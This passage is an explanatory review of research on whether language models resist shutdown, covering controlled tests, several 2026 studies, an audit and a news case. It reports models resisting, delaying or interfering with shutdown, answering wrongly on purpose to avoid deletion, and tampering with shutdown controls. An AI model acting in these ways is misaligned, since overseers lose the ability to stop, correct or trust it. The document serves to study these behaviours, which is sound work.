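Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the same kind of test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down, so the failures include runs in which it hesitated or tried to save its work first.

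| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over the maths problems | 100% |
| Same precedence, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

The instructions about precedence also worked in every run for o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, at least in this test. A replication that BlueDot published also found no resistance from o4-mini once the instructions were clear.

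Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. When Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning cited the need to finish its main task or at least keep its progress. In a third of its failures under the original instructions, the reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after the instruction to allow shutdown, but 89% of them mentioned this possibility.

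These results are strong evidence against a robust survival drive, which should have appeared when the model faced being wiped. They are much weaker evidence against a learned tendency to avoid shutdown because it reduces reward. Once the model has submitted its answers, L is 0, so a model that had learned to protect its reward would comply too. It might also comply when the instructions put shutdown first, if training had rewarded it for following the prompt. A model that was reasoning about the task would behave the same way in both cases.

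Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried Palisade's own clarified instructions, which worked less well than theirs. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for self-preservation.

One reader of the post argued that the model had probably recognised that staying on would help with its task, but had given more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, clearer instructions suppress one case of a general pattern, and more reinforcement learning on long tasks will strengthen that pattern. One of the post's authors replied that the experiment showed only narrow reasoning about an assigned task, and that it was not evidence that training had made the model preserve itself in general, although it didn't rule this out.

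The author and the critic disagreed about how much control instructions give developers. The author argued that if developers can set a model's goal in a prompt, they can also state constraints there that take priority. The critic replied that a model could be dangerous without a lasting goal, because it could work out again in every conversation that staying on is useful.

Another reader questioned whether the original instructions were ambiguous, since a student told to let somebody take their pen during a quiz would not normally hide it. The reply was that the test resembled an escape room, where a player might take a warning that the game is about to end as part of the puzzle. The same reader proposed replacing the maths task with a goal that developers had trained into the model. The reply to this was a prediction of stronger resistance. The proposed experiment would come closer to testing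 what training does.

### Tests of 2026 models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and let seven newer models respond. In the main experiment, the models could check whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers also tested requests that the models couldn't check, and forged requests hidden in files or query results, which the models should have ignored. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

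| Model | Didn't comply, could check | Didn't comply, couldn't check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

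A model that often ignores requests to stop may be cautious rather than reluctant to stop. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests it couldn't check, but it always stopped when it could check them, and it accepted only one forged request. Caution would explain that pattern better than a learned aversion to being interrupted. Caution is a less likely explanation for some other failures. In recorded conversations with real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after a check had confirmed the request, and about a quarter prioritized the task.

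The timing of the failures is a rough test of whether models resist shutdown because they have learned that it loses them reward. If a model is rewarded only for finished work, a shutdown near the end loses at least as much expected reward as one at the beginning, and usually more, because success has become more likely. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, non-compliance did rise from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench it peaked around the middle, at 4.5%, and then fell to 1.9%. In the developer conversations it hardly changed. Learned loss of reward doesn't explain all three patterns, and the rise on SWE-bench could equally come from the model reasoning that the work is nearly done.

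The models' response to budget warnings may be a better clue to the effects of training. When the models couldn't check requests, they failed most often to comply with a message saying that they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop. They failed to stop 21% of the time on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. In the main experiment, Kimi responded to the same message by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Training with length limits would reward this kind of hurry. But a person who read the warning as a deadline might do the same, and Biyani and colleagues didn't compare models trained with different limits.

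Their method tests only whether a model stops when somebody asks, so a model that prevented its operator from asking would count as compliant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, instead gave agents decisions about themselves, such as whether to report their own faults, hand work to a replacement or carry out their own shutdown. They counted an agent as showing self-preservation if it acted to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome, or even if it protested before complying. Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the user did not get the outcome they needed.

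When the agents gave a reason, they most often cited their own fate (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%). They cited their own fate in 10% of all episodes when they faced permanent deletion, but in only 3% when they faced restriction instead. They cited the task in 12% of all episodes under both conditions.

Having learned that interruption loses reward doesn't readily explain the concern about deletion. Reward in training normally depends on the current episode, so deleting a model afterwards doesn't reduce its reward. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. A model that had only learned to earn reward for correct answers would answer correctly in both cases. Imitation of stories about threatened machines,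 or reasoning from a goal that extends beyond the episode, fits this result better.

Some agents seemed to be protecting something other than themselves. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents opposed a cost cut that would remove an ordinary tool at least as often as one that would remove the agents themselves (64% vs. 51%).

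Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found more support for an explanation based on the task. They gave ten models office and computing tasks with forbidden shortcuts, such as tampering with shutdown controls or using another team's budget. The models took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the models couldn't finish the task honestly, whereas presenting the situation as a threat to the model's existence had no comparable effect. One would expect this if training rewards finished tasks, but also if a model is too zealous in following an instruction to finish.

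How often a model resists shutdown can depend greatly on the test. In an audit that DeepSeek paid for, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI found that V4 Pro interfered with its shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). The same model's highest rate in Biyani and colleagues' experiments was 16%.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from actual use, in which an internal OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant read that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart, but dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. An OpenAI safety researcher said that this wasn't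 misaligned behaviour, but that a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. Foresight about shutdown can also be useful, since these preparations resemble what Orseau and Armstrong wanted from a robot, which was to put down its box before a scheduled stop.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

A finished model has been through every stage of training, so its behaviour alone can't show what reinforcement learning contributed. An early comparison by Perez and colleagues, which Davaripour (2026) cites in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, found that models expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, the reward comes from a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, so training can directly reward certain statements about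 shutdown, even if no model ever loses reward by being stopped.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It tested versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive points in its training. Each version answered 76 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, deception and running copies of itself. Another language model judged whether the answers showed the targeted behaviour.

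| Stage of training | Share of answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation of example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

More than half of the initial rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final version was well below the starting point. A larger model in the same family also started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%. This is evidence against a general claim that reinforcement learning makes models more self-preserving. But Alparslan and colleagues don't give separate results for shutdown, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average. They also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned for longer, the cutoff may have removed more of their conclusions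 before the answers were judged.

The training rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and Alparslan and colleagues note that such rewards give a model little direct reason to preserve itself. Neither the rise nor the fall can therefore easily be explained by the model learning that it loses reward when it is shut down. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans also found wider effects of training in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent, and it then behaved more selfishly in other tests as well. Reinforcement learning can evidently change behaviour that the reward didn't target, so even a clear rise in shutdown avoidance after training wouldn't prove that the model had learned it from interruptions.

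Models can also acquire self-preserving behaviour without any reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports on models trained to imitate short written answers, which argued that shutdown would destroy accumulated context and leave work unfinished. The training carried over to 36 test conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one conversation, a judge gave the model 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it argued clearly for its continued operation, although it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Such arguments are less concentrated in ordinary human text than in this training data, but the result shows that imitation could explain a model's self-preserving behaviour even if the model never learned that shutdown reduces reward.

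The closest evidence that reward can teach a language model to avoid shutdown comes from a small Llama model trained by Cullen and colleagues. The model usually chose to influence its overseer unless they trained it with DReST. But its prompts stated the outcome of each choice, so it didn't have to be shut down to learn what it would lose.

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the matter: training copies of the same language model with and without interruptions and comparing them. A reasonable design would train three copies on the same tasks and give each a harmless way to prevent a stop. The first copy would train without interruptions. The second would lose its reward whenever the software stopped it at random. The third would be stopped just as often, but the software would discard the interrupted attempts. The researchers would then test all three on new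 tasks with a different off switch. If only the second copy avoided shutdown, imitation and ambiguous instructions could not explain the difference, because all three would have learned from the same text and received the same instructions.
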